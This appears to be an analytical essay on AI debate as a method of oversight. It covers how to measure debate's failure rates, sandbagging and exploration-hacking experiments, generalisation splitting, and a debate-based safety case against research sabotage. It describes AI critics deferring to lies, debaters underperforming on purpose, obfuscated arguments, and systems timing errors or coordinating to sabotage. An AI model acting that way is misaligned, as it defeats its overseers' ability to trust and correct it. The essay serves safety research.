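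The relevant number of debates can be much smaller than the total. A judge can wrongly accept a claim only if it is false, so if 30 of the 300 debates concern false claims, the bound on how often the judge accepts a false claim is 9.5%. If the dishonest debater tried to obfuscate in only 15 of those, the bound on how often obfuscation succeeds is 18%.

Repeated verdicts on the same question don't count as separate questions. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges, but the debates covered only 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. Even if every verdict had been right, the upper bound on the share of questions where debate fails would have been about 3%. If success depends mainly on the technology, there are only ten independent cases and the bound rises to 26%.

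Even a large test can't measure how often debate fails on questions the test had no chance of including. Suppose 5% of the questions people ask need long arguments, and debate fails on 40% of these and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is then 2%. A random sample of 300 questions would include about 15 that need long arguments and reveal about six errors. But researchers can't score a random sample, because they don't know all the answers. If they test only questions with short arguments, they may see 300 correct verdicts and report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

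This selection is hard to avoid. A question usually has a known answer because someone found a manageable way to check it, and such questions probably leave less room for obfuscation. Researchers can sometimes get around this by building a problem from its solution, as in the factoring example, but few of the questions people want answered can be built this way.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can also insert known errors into sound arguments and count how many the critic finds. Suppose the critic finds 90% of the planted errors, and also finds 45 natural errors in 10,000 ordinary arguments. If it finds natural errors as often as planted ones, there were about 50 and it missed five. If natural errors are harder to find, the same 45 discoveries imply many more:

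| Share of natural errors that the critic finds | Flawed arguments in 10,000 | Flawed arguments missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as with planted errors | 50 | 5 |
| 45% | 100 | 55 |
| 9% | 500 | 455 |
| 2% | 2,250 | 2,205 |

The researchers would see the same figures in all four cases. The last row is plausible, since 2% is the chance of finding the error in a 1,024-step argument by checking 20 steps. Planted errors are probably easier to catch because a person thought of each one and knows where it is, whereas even the debater who built an obfuscated argument doesn't know where its error is. The estimate would be more useful if researchers planted errors of varying difficulty and reported the catch rate for each level, though they would still have to guess which level natural obfuscation resembles.

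Planted flaws can also be used for training. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends aggressively training critics to point out flaws that people have planted or already know about. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying some behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. A critic could do this by almost never raising its most useful objections. If developers then test the critic on the same kind of flaw they trained it on, its catch rate will probably overstate how well it finds other kinds.

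Brown, Kirch and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a critic can miss many lies even when it knows the correct answers. One model answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them. A critic, Llama-3.1-8B, had to agree or disagree with each answer. The researchers used only questions that the critic could answer correctly when asked directly. Before they trained it, the critic caught only 56% of the lies about health. After they trained it to defer to the liar on health questions, it caught only 8%.

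Next, they tried to undo this with reinforcement learning. A perfect judge withheld the reward every time the critic agreed with a lie about health. Weaker judges did so less often, the weakest only 10% of the time. Even then, exposing a lie earned a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.9 for agreeing with it. The weaker the judge, the further the critic's catch rate stayed below that of a copy that had never learned to defer. With the perfect judge, the critic's catch rate had reached about 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still rising, while the copy's had levelled off near 90% much earlier.

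A test with planted lies would have revealed this critic's weakness if it had included enough health questions. But if health had made up only 5% of the test and the critic had caught 90% of the other lies, its overall catch rate would have been about 86%, and nobody could tell from that figure that it misses nearly all lies about health.

### Repeating the debate

Researchers can also detect errors by running a second debate on the same question with different debaters or a different way of splitting the claim. If two debates on a yes-or-no question end in opposite verdicts, one verdict must be wrong. Across a set of questions, the average error rate of the two runs is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, and researchers can calculate this lower bound without knowing the correct answers.

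Agreement between two runs is much weaker evidence, because the same obfuscated argument can mislead the judge in both. Suppose each run is wrong on 5% of 1,000 questions and the errors are independent. The runs disagree on about 95 questions and are both wrong on only two or three. Now suppose that on 100 of the questions an obfuscated argument misleads the judge in both runs, while errors on the other 900 stay independent at 5%. The runs now disagree on about 86 questions. From that number, a researcher who assumes independence would infer an error rate of 4.5%, but the real rate is 14.5%.

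*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on repetition to protect an AI company's research. A system works inside a sealed data centre and sends out a paper, and the company uses the paper only if it passes all *n* debates. This protects well against independent errors, but much less against a blind spot that all the debates share.

Current AI models may well share blind spots. A comment under *When does debate help a weak judge* raised the possibility that a critic misses the same errors as a judge from the same model family, and suggested testing critics from other families. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, training with AI judges worked slightly worse than training with artificial judges that caught the same share of lies, selected at random. The researchers suggest that the AI judges kept missing lies on the same questions, so the critic could safely keep deferring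 on those questions, but they did not test this.

Agreement among judges can be even less informative if they confer before voting. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical AI judges discuss a debate, correct judges in the minority abandoned their answer more often than incorrect judges in the minority adopted the right one. This was true even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels made up of different models. These results are a good reason to vary the models and to record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

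Repeating a debate does little to expose a well-hidden flaw, even when the runs are independent. If each debate checks a random 20 of 1,024 steps, there is a 37% chance that 50 debates all miss the one error. Trying other decompositions doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues proved that their lower bound on the number of human judgements applies to each individual claim, using the best available decomposition of that claim. If even that decomposition is fragile, researchers who treat human judgement as a black box can't switch to another and find the flaw without many human judgements.

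### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show which side of a debate was right, as when a patch fails to stop attacks or a forecast comes true. Of the four methods, comparing debate results with what happened later is the only one that can measure failures on questions nobody could check at the time of the debate.

The estimated failure rate depends on how quickly faults become visible. Suppose a company has adopted 1,000 proposals and ten have visibly failed within a year. If a faulty proposal has a 20% chance of failing visibly in its first year, about 50 were faulty, but if the chance is 2%, about 500 were. Obfuscated arguments could make the estimate less reliable if they mostly defend proposals whose harm takes a long time to appear.

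Outcomes also cover only the proposals that the company accepted, unless it tries a random sample of the rejected ones that can do little harm. By the time the results arrive, the company may have replaced the model, so the failure rate would describe a system it no longer uses. And if a plan is dangerous, the company observes the failure only after the harm has happened. Bowman and colleagues recommend sandwiching partly because experts can catch mistakes before they have consequences in the outside world.

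### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Except for outcomes, these methods provide exact figures only for questions or errors that researchers can already check. The safety case sketch proposes comparing human judgements with correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, but acknowledges that the result may not apply to other subjects. In those other subjects, developers could check whether judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, but they would miss biases that nobody has identified.

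Some evidence suggests that debate works differently when critics cannot check an answer. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compares 19 published results from systems in which AI models criticise each other's work. Criticism improved results, often by 8 to 16 percentage points, on tasks such as arithmetic and programming, where a critic can test an answer. Its effects were mixed or negative on tasks that required subjective judgement, where critics invented problems and the models they criticised accepted them. Most of these systems have no separate judge, so the comparison applies only loosely to debate as a method of supervision, but it is a reason not to apply a failure rate measured on code to research plans.

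Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic and judge meet the two-part threshold before using debate on a new kind of question. This is sensible, but developers need correct answers to tell whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesize that their results transfer to subjects where correct answers are unavailable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the related concern that the gap in ability between a weak AI judge and a stronger debater may not resemble the gap between people and a superhuman system.

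Researchers can study transfer by treating a checkable subject as if it were uncheckable. They train debaters on other subjects, then use the answer key to check how the debaters behave on the held-out one. Brown and colleagues did something close to this in a second experiment. They started with a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had already trained to answer every question wrongly. Two copies then debated multiple-choice questions while reinforcement learning rewarded the winner. The researchers instructed the debaters to underperform on health questions by always answering "A", and to answer normally on everything else.

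Accuracy on the other subjects recovered towards the original model's level, but accuracy on health recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed that recovery further. The researchers first suspected that the debaters were colluding, but the debaters agreed with each other less on health questions than on other subjects. Debaters that tried to underperform also tended to lose reward, so they weren't fooling the judges.

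The explanation became clearer when the researchers changed the mix of training questions:

| Training questions | Health accuracy with the instruction to underperform | Health accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| About 14% health | Recovered slowly | Recovered quickly |
| Half health | Recovered as fast as other subjects | Recovered quickly |
| No health | Hardly improved | Recovered almost as well as other subjects |

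Without the instruction, debaters that had learned to answer correctly on other subjects also did so on health. With it, improvement on one set of questions stopped carrying over to the other, which Brown and colleagues call generalisation splitting. They guess that a debater that begins by thinking about how to underperform is in a situation its training on other subjects never covered. The split did not appear when they had debaters write a haiku before answering health questions, so behaving differently was not enough by itself to cause it.

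So performance on checkable questions predicted performance on the held-out subject well when the model approached both in the same way, and very poorly when it didn't. Developers would need to know which case they are in, and they can't learn this from accuracy on the checkable questions. They could look for signs that the model reasons differently about the two, but a model could do so without stating it.

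In a companion post, Brown and colleagues list what has to happen for training to remove an unwanted behaviour. Training must include questions that elicit it, the model must sometimes depart from it, the departure must change the reward, the reward must change the model, and the change must carry over to other questions. Any of these steps can fail even if the model isn't deliberately resisting. If developers leave out questions whose answers they can't check, they depend entirely on the change carrying over from questions they can check. If they include those questions, the judge may give the same reward whether or not the model departs from the behaviour.

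The experiments used fairly small models, multiple-choice questions and behaviour that the researchers deliberately introduced. They show that a split can occur, but not how often one would arise on its own. The researchers also didn't test any realistic countermeasures.

Obfuscation could make a critic's catch rate on checkable questions a poor guide to its catch rate on uncheckable ones, even if the critic is equally honest on both. Brown and colleagues' debaters were able to answer the health questions but had instructions not to, whereas a critic facing an obfuscated argument may be trying as hard as it can. If uncheckable questions tend to need longer and more fragile arguments, an honest critic will miss more of the errors in them than its catch rate on checkable questions suggests.

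## What a partial guarantee is worth in practice

Suppose developers overcame these problems and showed that debate fails on at most 1 in 1,000 decisions. Over a million decisions, they should expect up to about 1,000 errors. If each error wastes an hour of an engineer's time, they lose about half a year of one person's work, which most companies could easily absorb.

But 100 of the million decisions might be ones where a mistake causes a disaster. If errors occur at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 100 is wrong. A dishonest system that chooses when to fail can get all 100 wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is then 1 in 10,000, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. Developers can use an average guarantee to plan for the total number of errors, but not to trust a particular decision that a dishonest system might get wrong on purpose.

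### When errors can be corrected

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In particular, no AI system can corrupt its own training or seize control before retraining changes its behaviour. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few errors can do irreversible harm. The same software patch can be low-stakes on a test machine and high-stakes in a hospital's infusion pumps.

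Christiano also gives a formal version. Let *D* be the largest loss a single bad decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to the order of *D* × *k* × √*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision would then shrink over time.

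This assumes that training rewards exactly the right behaviour. If the reward is wrong on a share ε of decisions, there is a further loss of the order of *D* × ε × *T*, which retraining can't remove. With *k* = 10 and ε = 1/1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the two losses compare as follows:

| Decisions | Loss while the system adapts | Loss from errors in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 *D* | 10 *D* |
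| 1 million | 10,000 *D* | 1,000 *D* |
| 100 million | 100,000 *D* | 100,000 *D* |
| 10 billion | 1 million *D* | 10 million *D* |

An obfuscated argument that the judge accepts adds to the last column, because retraining rewards the error instead of correcting it. Christiano also warned that low stakes for each decision don't make the whole situation safe, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand.

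### A safety case built on debate

The fullest attempt to use such a guarantee is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is for a hypothetical company that uses an AI system slightly more capable than people to do AI research. It focuses on the risk that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

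One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy.
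2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during deployment.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Debate provides the reward during training. In deployment, the company still uses debate to assess every answer and action, and regularly retrains the system on the results. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement.

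To support the first claim, Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. A plateau in rewards isn't enough, because exploration hacking could also cause one. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward then falls sharply, the estimator had been passing up better replies.

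Researchers don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee of this kind, and one that covers every hidden strategy may be impossible. For example, if a debater knew a password that would settle a question, no realistic amount of trial and error would reveal that it was withholding the password.

To support the second claim, the developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as a full procedure in which debaters expand every branch of the argument and judges assess every endpoint, and that those answers are mostly true. The full procedure would take far too much work to run, and it could still give wrong answers. A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches, like "the iceberg" in the early human debates, and judges who see only the endpoints wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can catch this trick.

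Continued training supports the third claim. If the system starts to behave differently after deployment, debates should penalise the new errors and retraining should remove them. This works only for errors the judge detects, and only if the company can tolerate the errors that occur before the next update.

### When a few errors are enough

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They argue that sabotaging a paper would still take many bad actions, more than the system could take in one run at its permitted error rate. Whether this is true depends heavily on how the errors are distributed.

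A system that takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 will take two bad actions in an average run. If sabotage requires ten bad actions and errors are independent, fewer than 1 in 20,000 runs will contain enough of them. But a system that takes ten bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others has the same error rate, and it sabotages 20% of its runs. To limit sabotage to 1 run in 1,000 whatever the pattern of errors, the developer would need an error rate of at most 1 in 200,000.

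Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the system to coordinate across runs, but the system could misbehave whenever the research was about a particular topic, such as detecting deception in AI models, without any communication between runs. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that separate runs could coordinate because the same underlying model produces them.

They also note that continued training might make the system more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to commit sabotage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for giving too little attention to hazards that arise over a system's life. Rising capability is a good example, because the company would have to keep revising its estimate of how many bad actions it can tolerate.

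In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and training on them before the system takes any. They think this might make the third claim hold, but would only partly restore the fourth.

They also hope that people make fewer mistakes about the most harmful actions. That is plausible when the harm is obvious, but it is less likely to help with obfuscation. How hard it is to find an error depends on the structure of the argument, and the argument for a disastrous plan can have the same structure as the argument for a harmless one.

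### The step that obfuscation breaks

Obfuscation breaks the second claim because debate no longer reliably matches the full procedure. The full procedure would expose the false endpoint, but a debate that follows a single branch will probably miss it. The third and fourth claims depend on the second claim's bound on the error rate, so without that bound they are unsupported.

Buhl and colleagues hope that prover-estimator debate can prevent this. They write that the protocol will "simply return no answer" for questions without a stable argument.

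That would stop obfuscated arguments from producing false acceptances, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol doesn't work quite like this. Its prover always answers yes or no, and bad arguments show up only as a low average payoff over many questions. A developer who wants to withhold individual answers needs an additional rule for choosing which ones, and the payoff from a single debate is too noisy to base that rule on.

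Withholding answers also weakens the second claim. Debate no longer matches the full procedure, which would have accepted the true claims that debate leaves unanswered. At best, the developer can show that the answers debate does give are mostly correct.

The company then has to decide what the agent should do when a debate about its next action ends without an answer. If just 1% of good actions are rejected after debate, the agent will face about 20 rejections over 2,000 good actions. The agent can look for alternatives that are easier to justify, but the research will then drift towards whatever is easiest to defend.

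The final check on the paper has a similar drawback. Suppose that a sabotaged paper has a 30% chance of passing each debate, that a sound one has a 90% chance, and that the results are independent. If a paper must pass ten debates, about 6 in a million sabotaged papers will get through, but only 35% of sound ones will.

Even completely fixing this step would leave large gaps. Besides exploration and systematic human error, Buhl and colleagues list the lack of experiments, high-stakes settings, and the question of how far honest answers lead to safe actions. They deliberately left two evidence boxes in their diagram blank, one for the claim that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium and one for the claim that small errors won't change the procedure's conclusions.

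They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and in the forum version they add that they "aren't confident that the holes can be patched". Brown-Cohen and colleagues still say in the July 2026 version of their work that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill".

An external review of another safety case shows why such gaps matter. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was incapable of scheming, and the reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that unresolved objections made it impossible to assess either the remaining risk or the level of confidence. The reviewers also found weak assumptions about human oversight. The debate sketch would presumably do no better by these standards, though Buhl and colleagues offered it to guide research, not to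 justify deployment.

### The case for using debate anyway

A company can reject the full safety case and still think debate is worth using. It may only need a method that improves on unaided judgement, errs towards rejection, and works alongside other evidence.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman points out that many of the worst scenarios require a model to convince people of something false. The more often people can get true answers from models, the fewer opportunities a model has to do so. Ngo expects debate to fail eventually, but hopes it will first raise the complexity of the arguments that people can evaluate reliably, which could help them develop something better.

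Buhl and colleagues likewise suggest combining debate with other evidence, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. If debate misses 10% of bad proposals and a second check misses 20% for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 2%. But an obfuscated argument may defeat both debate and expert review, because both require someone to find the flaw. A limited trial or a test of the model's behaviour is a better second check because it doesn't depend on following the argument.

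### An adversary that chooses when to fail

The main objection comes from computer security. In his comment under Ngo's post, Yudkowsky gave the example of a buffer overflow attack, in which an abnormally large input overwrites exactly the part of a computer's memory that gives the attacker control. Random inputs might not produce such an attack before the end of the universe, but an attacker can design one. A system's average behaviour on typical inputs is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure. Similarly, a good record in ordinary debates is weak evidence that a debater is trustworthy if it could be saving its obfuscated arguments for the few decisions that matter to its goals.

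Buhl and colleagues have a good reply, because their fourth claim already assumes an adversary. If the errors the system can make would do little harm, it doesn't matter much when it chooses to make them. But then much of the safety comes from the sealed data centre, the resets and the system's limited role. The objection still applies wherever people want to use debate without those restrictions.

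A system may also do harm without giving a wrong answer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the debate conveys by choosing which true points to make and how to frame them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that papers could contain misleading statements that aren't technically false.

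Guarantees would be more useful if they specified the adversary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. The original version carried over the assumption that oversight designed for human employees would also work on an AI system. No measurement could count against that assumption, so the revised version replaces it with a claim that checks detect at least a stated share of attempts by a stated kind of adversary, with few enough false alarms for developers to keep working.

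A developer could make a similar claim about debate, for example that judges reject at least 95% of the false arguments from a debater trained to obfuscate and at most 20% of sound arguments of the same length. Nobody has measured either figure, but both are much closer to what a company needs to know than an average over ordinary questions. The claim would still cover only adversaries no better at obfuscation than the one tested.

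### What people do without a verdict

The other objection is that a method can be too cautious to protect anyone, because people may turn to a weaker check when debate rejects a true argument or gives no verdict.

Imagine that a company receives 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad. Its usual hurried review approves half of the bad proposals and 90% of the good ones. Debate settles 600 proposals, 20 of them bad, and its only mistake is to accept one bad proposal. The other 400, of which 80 are bad, get no verdict:

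| Policy | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of everything | 50 | 90 |
| Debate, then hurried review of the rest | 41 | 32 |
| Debate, then rejection of the rest | 1 | 320 |

When debate reaches a verdict, it is almost always right. But if the company uses hurried review for the unresolved proposals, it still accepts 41 bad proposals, down from 50. It could avoid nearly all of these by rejecting every unresolved proposal, but it would also reject 320 good ones. A company under commercial pressure may not keep to that policy for long.

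Defenders of debate can answer that it at least shows reviewers which proposals need more scrutiny. Reviewers have 400 proposals to assess instead of 1,000, so they can spend two and a half times as long on each. If this reduces the share of bad proposals they approve from 50% to 20%, the company accepts 17 bad proposals in total. This is a strong reply when the unresolved proposals are merely complicated. Extra time helps much less if their arguments are obfuscated, because even the debaters can't find the errors.

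Wei Dai and Irving discussed a form of this problem in the comments on the forum version of the safety case. Irving had suggested using formal theories in place of some human judgements. Dai objected that such theories give wrong answers to some questions, and that nobody can say exactly where they hold. For example, he thought it would be disastrous if debates settled physics questions with Newtonian physics instead of human judgement, especially with adversaries around.

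Irving replied that people often know the limits of a theory before they have a better one. Physicists know the speeds and scales at which they have tested Newton's laws, so a debater could show that a question falls outside that range without explaining relativity. People would then get no answer instead of a wrong one, even if the AI systems knew the better theory.

Irving accepted that this limits what people can get from their AI systems. The limit is reasonable if they can manage without the missing answers. He conceded that this reasoning fails if they can only succeed by using the better theory, for example because competing AI systems already use it.
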